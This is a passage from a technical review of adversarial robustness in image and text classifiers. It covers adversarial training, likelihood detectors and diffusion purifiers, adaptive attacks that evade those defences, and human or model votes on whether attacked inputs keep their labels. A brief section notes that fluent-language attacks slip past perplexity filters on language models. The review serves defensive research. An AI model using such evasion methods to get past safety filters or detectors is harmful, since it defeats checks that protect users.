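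The perceptual attack remains unsolved. It cuts the accuracy of the model trained against it to 2.4%, using changes small enough that people have trouble seeing them.

### Training on many transformations

Developers can train a model on several known attacks at once. Kang and colleagues trained on both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, using whichever raised the loss more on each image. This took twice the computation of $L_2$ training and raised the mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint training on $L_\infty$ and warping attacks never matched training on warping alone, even against warping.

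On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model on four attacks in the same worst-case way, and it withstood all four on 21.4% of images. Perceptual training that measured distance with the network being trained reached 21.9% without using any of the four attacks, in a quarter of the time. Using AlexNet to measure distance raised this to 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the model trained on the four attacks.

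Random transformations take far less computation than searches, and they help somewhat without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised it only from 13.4 to 19.0. Both results are well below the 50.7 that $L_2$ training reached, but neither method lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

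Combining random transformations with pixel attacks works better. The table shows results by Kaufmann and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, which uses eight attacks that were not used in training. PixMix is another method that mixes training images with other pictures. Meta noise generation trains a small network to produce varied perturbations for training the classifier. The generated images come from a diffusion model and outnumber the original training set a thousand to one.

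| Training | Untouched | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 (TRADES) | 84.3% | 41.4 |
| $L_2$, 1 | 82.3% | 45.8 |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 (TRADES), with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4 |
| meta noise generation | 88.9% | 51.1 |
| $L_\infty$, 4/255, on generated images | 92.4% | 51.5 |
| $L_2$, 0.5, on generated images | 95.2% | 51.2 |

PixMix adds six points to the pixel-trained model it builds on and also raises accuracy on untouched images. Kaufmann and colleagues report an increase from 21.4 to 51.1 with meta noise generation, but the 21.4 comes from a weak $L_2$ model. Compared with the $L_2$ model in the table, the gain is about five points.

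Plain norm-bounded training on the generated images does as well as any method designed for several attacks, while using smaller bounds. More samples from the data distribution may help because they include more of the ordinary variation that a pixel bound leaves out. This would fit the finding by Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold errors shrink as the training set grows. But the best of these models still fails on almost half of the attacked images, and CIFAR-10 is much easier than ImageNet.

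## Defences that assume attacks are out of distribution

Unlike adversarial training, detectors and purifiers leave the classifier unchanged and work on its input. A detector computes a statistic of each input and rejects the input if the value would be unusual for ordinary data. A purifier uses a learned model of the data to move each input closer to ordinary data, then passes the result to the classifier. Both assume that an attacked input differs from ordinary data in some recognisable way, and in-distribution adversarial examples violate that assumption by definition.

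### The likelihood test in PixelDefend

PixelDefend, the 2017 defence mentioned earlier, both detects and purifies, using a density model called PixelCNN. Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on clean images only, so it has no information about any attack or classifier. It goes through an image one colour value at a time and gives each value a probability based on the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the image:

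$$p(X)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The detector uses it in three steps:

1. Compute the likelihood of each of the $N$ training images.
2. Compute the likelihood of the new input and count the training images whose likelihood is no higher. Call this count $T$.
3. Compute the p-value $(T+1)/(N+1)$ and reject the input if it falls below a chosen threshold.

If the input came from the training distribution, its probability rank among the training images would be random, so every p-value would be equally likely. A threshold of 0.01 therefore rejects about 1% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it rejects an input when fewer than about 500 of them are at least as improbable.

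The p-values of unmodified test images were spread almost evenly. Images whose pixels had been changed by up to 8/255 to fool an ordinary ResNet had much lower p-values, most clearly when the changes were large. But random noise of the same size also lowered the p-values, although it reduced the ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. The test therefore detects disturbed images whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. Song and colleagues also found that PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's likelihood but not those that raise it.

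PixelDefend purifies an image by replacing each colour value in turn with the most probable one within 16 steps of the original. A much wider range would turn every image into the same most probable image. On CIFAR-10, purification raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

### Diffusion purification

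Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced PixelCNN with a diffusion model. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Mix the input with random noise, as in the training of a diffusion model, up to a chosen time $t^*$.
2. Run the denoising process from time $t^*$ back to zero, which produces a clean-looking image.
3. Give this image to an ordinarily trained classifier.

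The time $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). The CIFAR-10 experiments mostly used 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, roughly five times the largest change that an 8/255 attack can make to a pixel. The noise should hide the attack but leave the object visible.

Nie and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. But this is true of any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, so the theorem doesn't show that noise removes the attack before it removes the image's content. The second gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it is lowest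 with no purification. This theorem describes the harm from adding noise, and the evidence for the benefit comes from experiments.

DiffPure's results looked very good. On CIFAR-10, it reached 70.64% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. In another test, with a ResNet-50, its accuracy was 70.0% under an $L_\infty$ attack, 70.9% under an $L_2$ attack and 55.0% under slight warping, without training on any of these attacks.

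### How much of image space a network assigns to one class

Stutz and colleagues used distance tests to show that pixel attacks on ordinary networks leave the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues found another kind of evidence by measuring the region of image space that a network assigns to each class. This region contains every pixel array to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the class's probability until it passed 0.9.

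They measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinarily trained Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for natural images of a single class. The nearest-neighbour method from the background section gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues compare 3,060 with 20 in their summary, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large on either one. The gap is even wider for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for natural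 images. CLIP's region for a string of meaningless letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

A region that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about $(D-d)/6$, plus a term for directions in which the ellipsoid is too short to reach the point. Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

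Detectors and purifiers assume that attacks are out of distribution. This assumption has support if the "truck" region comes close to a photograph of a cat in thousands of directions and natural images vary in a few dozen at most, because nearly all the small changes that move the cat into the "truck" region would then take it out of the data distribution. The samples also look like noise.

Each search starts from random noise and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, which weakens the measurement. If the region comes near every noise image, the samples stay close to their starting points, which already vary in all 3,072 directions. The ratio of 3,060 would then show that the region passes close to almost every pixel array, but not that it fills much of the space. This affects the claim about the region's size more than the claim about attacks, because the explanation of attacks only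 requires the region to be close.

If large regions cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, mostly adversarially trained, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension of the regions fell, though unevenly, and the distance from a random image to the region grew. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. A network with 71.07% had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and its samples for those classes were recognisable to people as the animals.

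Even the most robust models averaged about 250, compared with 10 for natural images. The correlation suggests that the assumption fits ordinary networks better than robust ones, whose regions contain fewer noise-like images for a detector to reject. It doesn't prove that shrinking the regions makes a network robust, since adversarial training could produce both effects. Salvatore and colleagues cite the on-manifold errors reported by Stutz and colleagues as evidence that not all errors lie off the manifold.

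### Why in-distribution errors get past both defences

A likelihood test can't detect in-distribution errors on Madan and colleagues' two boxes if the classes are equally common. The points are spread evenly over two boxes of equal size, so every possible input has the same density. The count $T$ then includes all $N$ training points, and the p-value is 1 for every input, including those the network gets wrong. Density also doesn't distinguish the errors on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres from correctly classified points on the same sphere.

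A different statistic could expose some of these errors. The network in the earlier example answers "second class" whenever the average of the coordinates exceeds 5. In 100 dimensions, points of the first class almost never have such an average, so a detector that checked the average would catch the attack. But its designer would have to know that this network goes wrong on high averages, and could then correct the network instead.

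A perfect purifier returns the nearest image in the data distribution, so it leaves an in-distribution adversarial example unchanged, and the classifier still gets it wrong. This is why the projection in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem improved unconstrained robustness but left in-distribution robustness unchanged. Some versions of PixelDefend skip images with high likelihood to avoid damaging ordinary pictures, so they also do nothing to adversarial examples with high likelihood.

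Diffusion purification is more complicated because it adds noise and then draws a new image that could have produced the noisy one, instead of returning the nearest image. Even an ordinary photograph therefore comes back slightly altered. If an in-distribution error occupies only a thin region of image space, this redrawing may happen to move the image out of it. If the region is wider, as when a classifier fails on every view of a chair from a certain angle, the redrawn image will still show the chair from that angle and the classifier will still fail. With enough noise the angle would change, but the image would no longer show the chair.

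Changes of colour get past DiffPure for a similar reason. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it can't defend against them, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Song, Go and Jung's instructions to an image editor included changing an object's colour or material. The re-evaluations below tested purifiers on pixel attacks, where the assumption is most plausible, and not on such edited images, rendered views or latent attacks.

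### Re-evaluations of detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten published detectors. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them, and the paper concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

An attacker who does know about a detector can also imitate the statistics of natural images. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes the classifier's answer while keeping its hidden-layer activations close to those of natural images. The paper tests the attack on four published detectors protecting an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of natural images that each detector wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. A detector that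 guessed at random would wrongly reject 95%.

| Detector | Statistic | False alarms, ordinary pixel attack | False alarms, matched attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | density of the activations in the last hidden layer | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | likelihood under a mixture model for each class | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | change in the class scores when noise is added | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | nearest neighbours at every layer | 83% | 90% |

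The four detectors were weak even before the attack was adapted to them, because a system that rejects a third of its legitimate inputs is of little use. The matched attack then reduced all four to near-chance performance.

Detectors that judge a whole set of inputs are more sensitive, because small shifts in each image add up. One of these, SAMMD, detected an ordinary pixel attack every time with only 30 images. Against the matched attack, which fooled the classifier 97% of the time, it flagged only 6% of sets of 300 images, about its false-alarm rate on natural images. The detection rate rose to 78% with 1,000 images to test and another 1,000 for tuning. Matching one layer did not evade detectors that used other layers, so the attack had to match all of them.

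The attack also worked on an adversarially trained network, but less well. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, it and the ordinary pixel attack both succeeded 42% of the time. SAMMD detected 37% of the matched sets of 300 images and all of those from the ordinary attack. Evading detection also depends on access to the model. Images made against one ResNet-50 fooled another 46% of the time, and detection at the best layer caught 84% of the sets of 100 images.

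These images may still be out of distribution. They are norm-bounded pixel changes that resemble natural images in the network's activations, and a test on the pixels, such as PixelCNN's, might still flag them. Kaya and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Before the attack, a detector set to catch 95% of these foreign images falsely rejected 19% of ordinary inputs. After changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, catching 95% of them meant falsely rejecting 95% of ordinary inputs, even though the pictures still showed house numbers. A network's activations are therefore a poor stand-in for the data distribution, at least when an attacker is involved.

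### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector strong enough to be useful would also solve the problem it is meant to avoid. Suppose that a classifier with a detector handles attacks up to distance $\varepsilon$. It accepts clean images and classifies them correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every image within $\varepsilon$ of a clean one. We can then build a classifier with no detector that withstands attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$:

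1. Take an input $\hat x$ that may have been attacked, and search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the original classifier's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the clean image $x$, which lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Every accepted image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has the correct label, so the image found does too.

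Nobody could run this classifier, because it searches an enormous set of images for each answer. The theorem therefore allows for practical robust detectors even if practical robust classifiers don't exist. It is mainly useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Those 12 papers could have contained an unnoticed breakthrough, but it is far more likely that their detectors were weaker than they seemed.

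The construction works with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including distances in a latent space. A detector that reliably caught errors within a given latent distance would therefore yield a classifier that withstands latent changes of half that size.

### GradID, a recent detector

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) reports much better results than the older detectors achieved. It computes the gradient of the loss on each input with respect to the weights of the classifier's last layer. It then adds this gradient to a reference set of gradients from natural images and estimates how many dimensions the enlarged set spans. It labels the input adversarial if the estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean images.

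The table shows the share of attacked images it detected with two ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classifiers. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Attack | Largest change per pixel value | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.008 | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| BIM | 0.03 | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| DeepFool | no fixed limit | 92.7% | 85.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | no fixed limit | 100.0% | 87.6% |

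All five are pixel attacks that ignore the detector. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge this focus and leave adaptive attacks to future work. If the 98.4% held for every attack of up to 0.03, Tramèr's construction would turn an ordinarily trained network into one that resists changes of up to 0.015, about 4/255, on most images. Ordinary networks normally have almost no resistance to changes of that size.

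GradID's detection rates also don't account for false alarms. Thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles reject about 20% of clean images, and the comparison with other detectors leaves these out. A more serious problem is that the algorithm, as written, needs the input's true label to compute the loss. The gradient is close to zero when a classifier is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong, but anyone who has the true label can find the error by comparing it with the classifier's answer. If the experiments used the true label, their results are weak evidence of how GradID would perform in practice, where nobody knows the label.

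### Re-evaluations of purifiers

The table shows how purifiers performed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 once researchers used better methods to attack the purifier and the classifier together. The PixelDefend and DiffPure results are for ordinarily trained classifiers.

| Defence | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.84% |
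| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The PixelDefend result comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust. Song and colleagues had suspected that the combined system would be hard to attack, because their own attempts had produced useless gradients and took about 10 hours for 100 images. The other new figures come from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). ADP and GDMP also purify by denoising, while DISCO uses another kind of model.

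*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure separately and measured 45.83% accuracy, so the estimate of about 46% is fairly reliable. This is close to the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' first adversarially trained network and far below the accuracy of recent ones. DiffPure loses less accuracy under weaker attacks. When Lee and Kim limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, it kept 79.45%, about what Nie and colleagues had claimed. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a length of 1.74, more than three times that limit.

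Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. DiffPure produces a slightly different image each time, so an attacker can't know which one the classifier will see. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, even under their original evaluation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random draws, and concluded that diffusion purifiers avoid the most damaging attack directions but cannot remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification rarely returns an attacked image to the original and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that researchers still disagree about how to score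 a defence that can classify the same image differently each time.

Attacks that imitate natural images are the most effective here too. DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits the perceptual distance instead of the pixel distance. *TARO* (2026) reports that these changes stay closer to the statistics of natural images, which makes them hard for a denoiser to remove. On CIFAR-10, DiffBreak reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% robust accuracy. TARO's own purifier held up much better, but it is new, and the results in the table above are a reason to wait for independent attacks before trusting it.

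### Filters for improbable text

An equivalent of the likelihood test for language models is a filter that computes how probable a passage is under a language model and rejects passages with very improbable wording. This can catch attacks made of gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that exponentially many meaningless sequences lead a model to any given next word.

The filter misses attacks written in fluent language, because their wording is as probable as that of ordinary messages. An attacker who searches only among fluent sentences stays within the data distribution, as does one who searches only among a renderer's permitted camera settings. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, because it also rejects unusual but legitimate text, such as code, lists of names or text in a rare language.

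## Deciding whether the true label has changed

An attacker who can rewrite a sentence or redraw a digit has more freedom than one who can only change pixel values slightly, and may change the correct answer, for example by turning a "5" into a "6". An evaluation that keeps the old label then overstates how often the attack succeeds.

Suppose an attack starts from 1,000 images that a model classifies correctly and changes the model's answer on 900 of them, a reported success rate of 90%. People then label the 900 altered images and give 270 of them (30%) a new label. The original label still holds for the other 630, so the model truly fails on 63% of the inputs. With $s$ for the reported success rate and $r$ for the share of successes that people relabel,

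$$s_{\text{true}} = s\,(1-r) = 0.90\times 0.70 = 0.63$$

For text attacks, *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a corrected figure of this kind, called the "real" attack success rate.

The formula can miss errors in two ways. If a digit has become a "6" and the model answers "8", the model is wrong by either label, but the formula discards the case. If one of the 100 images on which the attack failed has become a "6" and the model still answers "5", the evaluation counts a mistake as robustness.

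### Changed labels inside the norm bound

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such hidden mistakes. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give to an image $x$, and let $f$ be a model that classifies $x$ correctly. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

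in which people still recognise some class. The true class changes within the bound and the model's answer does not. An ordinary norm-bounded attack aims for the reverse.

Their search starts from an MNIST digit and uses no model. It slightly rotates and shifts the training digits of every other class, finds the one closest to the starting digit, and changes the starting digit to look more like it, within the bound. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

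| Method | Limit (pixel scale 0–1) | Digits that changed label |
|---|---|---|
| automatic | 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| by hand | 0.3 per pixel | 26% |
| automatic | 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| by hand | 0.4 per pixel | 88% |
| automatic | number of changed pixels | 55% |

The successful attacks in the last row changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The paper's counts for this row (55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus) add up to 107 instead of 100, so at least one of them is wrong.

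On the 21 digits that changed label at a bound of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 7 times (33%), while the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at that bound never did. The sample is tiny, but the pattern held more widely. Among adversarially trained networks, those trained with larger bounds agreed with people less often, and even bounds below 0.1 made a network agree with people less often than an ordinary one.

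A certified network failed in the same way. For 87% of test digits, it provably keeps the original, correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade digits. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same even when the correct label has changed.

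A model can learn this behaviour because MNIST contains clues that are robust but misleading. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an "8" in this dataset and survives changes of 0.4, but it is little help in recognising handwritten eights in general. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made robust networks agree more with people, but those trained at large bounds still did worse than the ordinary network.

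Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that solves the problem is as hard as the classification task itself. The measure would have to place every image of $x$'s class closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Anyone who had it could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

These bounds are very large. A change of 0.4 is 102/255, and a change of 0.5 is enough for an attacker to turn every image grey. MNIST was the only dataset on which researchers could train networks to withstand such large changes, so the results don't show what happens at 8/255, the usual bound for CIFAR-10.

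### Misread images at the usual bound

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, gave an early answer for CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained many networks at 8/255 and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms approach zero as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with unlimited training images of perfect quality.

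To find out why, they collected the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network, which had 73.71% robust accuracy, misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled all of them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, and the rest showed no clear object.

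Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the average rater would score 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. They concluded that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark as currently defined.

The ceiling of about 93% robust accuracy, scored against the original labels, also applies to any other classifier that labels images as people do. Each invalid image lies within 8/255 of a test image, so such a classifier would give a wrong answer somewhere in that ball. A network could exceed the ceiling only by keeping the original label on images that people misread, as the robust MNIST networks did.

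The 90% figure is less certain. The raters' average score implies that they misread about 36% of the 2,629 attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy on the clean versions was 25% higher. If that means percentage points, people misread about 11% of the clean versions, which accounts for about three of the ten points between the human score and 100%. The photographs are small, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The three raters also belonged to the team that wanted to explain the plateau. The plateau is an extrapolation from networks that reach at most 74% to training runs of about $10^{30}$ operations, which would take 25,000 of the best accelerators of the time about 3,000 years.

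No larger study with outside raters seems to have repeated the measurement. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the same effect on CIFAR-100 for a defence that Fort helped to design. An earlier attack on the defence had exceeded the 8/255 bound by up to 20 times, because each round started from the last altered image instead of the original. Fort ran attacks that respected the bound and showed two successful results to a lecture audience with a short list of classes. Most of the audience labelled the attacked house a road and the attacked sea a mountain, as the model had. He writes that this happens "not infrequently", but two images are too few to estimate a rate.

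### Labels computed from the data source

A program that generates images can sometimes compute their labels too. The dataset in *When adversarial examples are excusable* consists of 60-by-60 images of curves, and the task is to say whether a curve crosses itself. A program turns a code into 100 points along a curve, draws the image from those points, and checks the same points for a crossing. It can therefore recompute the true label after every step of an attack on the code.

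Researchers can also estimate how close a curve lies to the true boundary between the classes. They search the codes for the nearest curve with the other label, using a second network to guide the search. The search may miss a closer curve, so it gives an upper limit on the distance. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34 that had seen 66 million curves classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. About 53% of its errors lay within the smallest distance tried, where curves barely cross or barely miss, compared with 6% of all curves.

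A pixel attack of Euclidean length 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut the network's accuracy to 12.86%, and the errors it caused were no closer to the true boundary than typical curves. An attack on the codes never cut accuracy below 94.8%. Its errors lay closer to the boundary than typical curves, though not as close as ordinary test errors. The paper calls such errors excusable because people also find these curves hard, but it bases this judgement on looking at samples. A network trained on noisy images kept 92.84% accuracy under pixel attacks of the same length, and its errors also lay near the boundary. The paper doesn't test networks adversarially trained on norm-bounded attacks.

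Larger changes to the code flipped the true label more often but caused fewer errors, because a curve pushed well past the boundary becomes an easy example of the other class. If the researchers had kept the old labels, they would have counted these curves as successful attacks and concluded that larger changes make the attack stronger.

The 94.8% may still overstate the network's performance. If the codes followed a normal distribution, as three-quarters of their 1,200 entries do, the geometry behind Ford and colleagues' formula would imply that, at an error rate of 1.25%, half the curves have an error within about 2.2 units. The largest attack allowed a change of 4.8 but found errors for far fewer curves. This is probably because the attack moves the network's answer away from the starting label, so once a curve has crossed the true boundary, the search moves it towards images that the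 network gets right. An attack that searched for errors against the recomputed label might find more of them.

The borderline pattern also depends on the classes touching. Madan and colleagues' two boxes and Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres have a gap between the classes, so no error there is close to a true boundary in this sense. Searches still found errors near almost every point when training data were limited.

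Computed labels, like the labels of rendered objects, can be formally correct on images that nobody could judge, because a crossing can be too small to show up in 3,600 pixels.

For photographs, the nearest substitute is a separate generator for each class, which ensures only that the image could have come from that class. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied automatic validators, which are autoencoders that reject any image they reconstruct badly. They compared five programs that generate test images, using 220 human assessors as a reference. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time, but the images did not always keep their expected label. A validator can't detect a changed label because it tests only whether an image belongs to the task, and a "5" redrawn as a neat "6"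 is still a digit.

### Human votes on images

People can label any image that shows something recognisable, but their answers depend on the options offered. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns, choosing among ten very different classes without a time limit. They were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. This is good evidence that the patterns leave the broad class visible, but it doesn't show whether people could still tell apart two breeds of dog, as an ImageNet classifier has to.

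Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a larger study on generated images. They took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255 and searched BigGAN's codes for pictures on which two of them disagreed. For each picture they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and used CMA-ES to minimise

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

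where $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to class $A$, and $f_2(B\mid x)$ is the probability that the second gives to class $B$. The code contained 128 noise values and two numbers that set the mixture of the two classes. Sixty people labelled the resulting 1,008 pictures, ten per picture, choosing between $A$ and $B$.

On pictures made so that two classifiers gave opposite answers, the four classifiers tested matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50%, because each person's choice could match only one of the two. The informative result is that none did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues show by simulation that a classifier that captured human judgement would have matched about 86% of the choices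 on these pictures.

This constraint doesn't apply to the comparison with classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So robust training within a small ball still leaves a model's class boundaries well away from people's for images that are far from any photograph. Among the 17 models, accuracy under norm-bounded attack did not predict agreement with people.

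These votes are better evidence about models than about true labels. The participants had to pick one of two classes, so a picture that looked like neither still received a label, and some of the shapes were ambiguous or hard to describe. Any study that uses votes to decide whether an attack has succeeded would need a third option, "neither". Votes also can't determine the true label when it depends on where the image came from, as in detecting AI-generated pictures.

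### Human votes on altered text

Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and text has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes that makes this unlikely in images. In one example from *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" in a negative review, so a sentiment classifier that then answered "positive" was right.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured how often this happens. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on off-the-shelf sentiment classifiers and showed the successful results to 378 people, mixed with unaltered reviews. People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts, so the paper reports that 28.14% moved to a different class. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered reviews. If they misread both kinds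 of text equally often, and a share $c$ of the altered texts has truly changed sentiment, then

$$0.7186 = 0.8878\,(1-c) + 0.1122\,c$$

which gives $c\approx 22\%$. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each attack.

| Attack | People gave the original label | Implied share with changed sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 33% |
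| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 23% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2% |

A reported success rate of 90% would fall to about 51% for CLARE but only to 88% for IGA, so a single correction for all attacks would be badly wrong. IGA also produced the "enthusiastic" example, so one striking example is poor evidence of how often an attack changes the true label. The estimates are too high if some altered texts became unclear instead of changing sentiment, and they cover only reviews with two possible labels.

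The wording of the question matters as much as the number of people asked. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, labels for original and altered movie reviews agreed 92% of the time on 100 examples. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new word kept the old one's meaning, for every attack tested. These findings are compatible because words such as "slow" and "boring" differ in meaning but both fit a negative review. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning rather than whether the two sentences are similar, since people may call them similar whenever only a few words differ. The simplest test of whether the label still holds is the one Dyrmishi and colleagues used, in which people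 label the altered text without seeing the original.

### Votes by other models

Human votes cost money, so researchers often use other models to check whether a label is still correct, as Song, Go and Jung did with their edited photographs.

A weak judge makes the attacked model look better than it is. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44.12% of Bartoldson and colleagues' 2,629 images, while the three human judges did so for about 64% on average. If GPT-4 had been the only judge, more than half of the network's failures would have counted as invalid, and its corrected robust accuracy would have been about 86% instead of 79%. Newer models may well be better judges, but their labels need to be compared with people's on attacked images.

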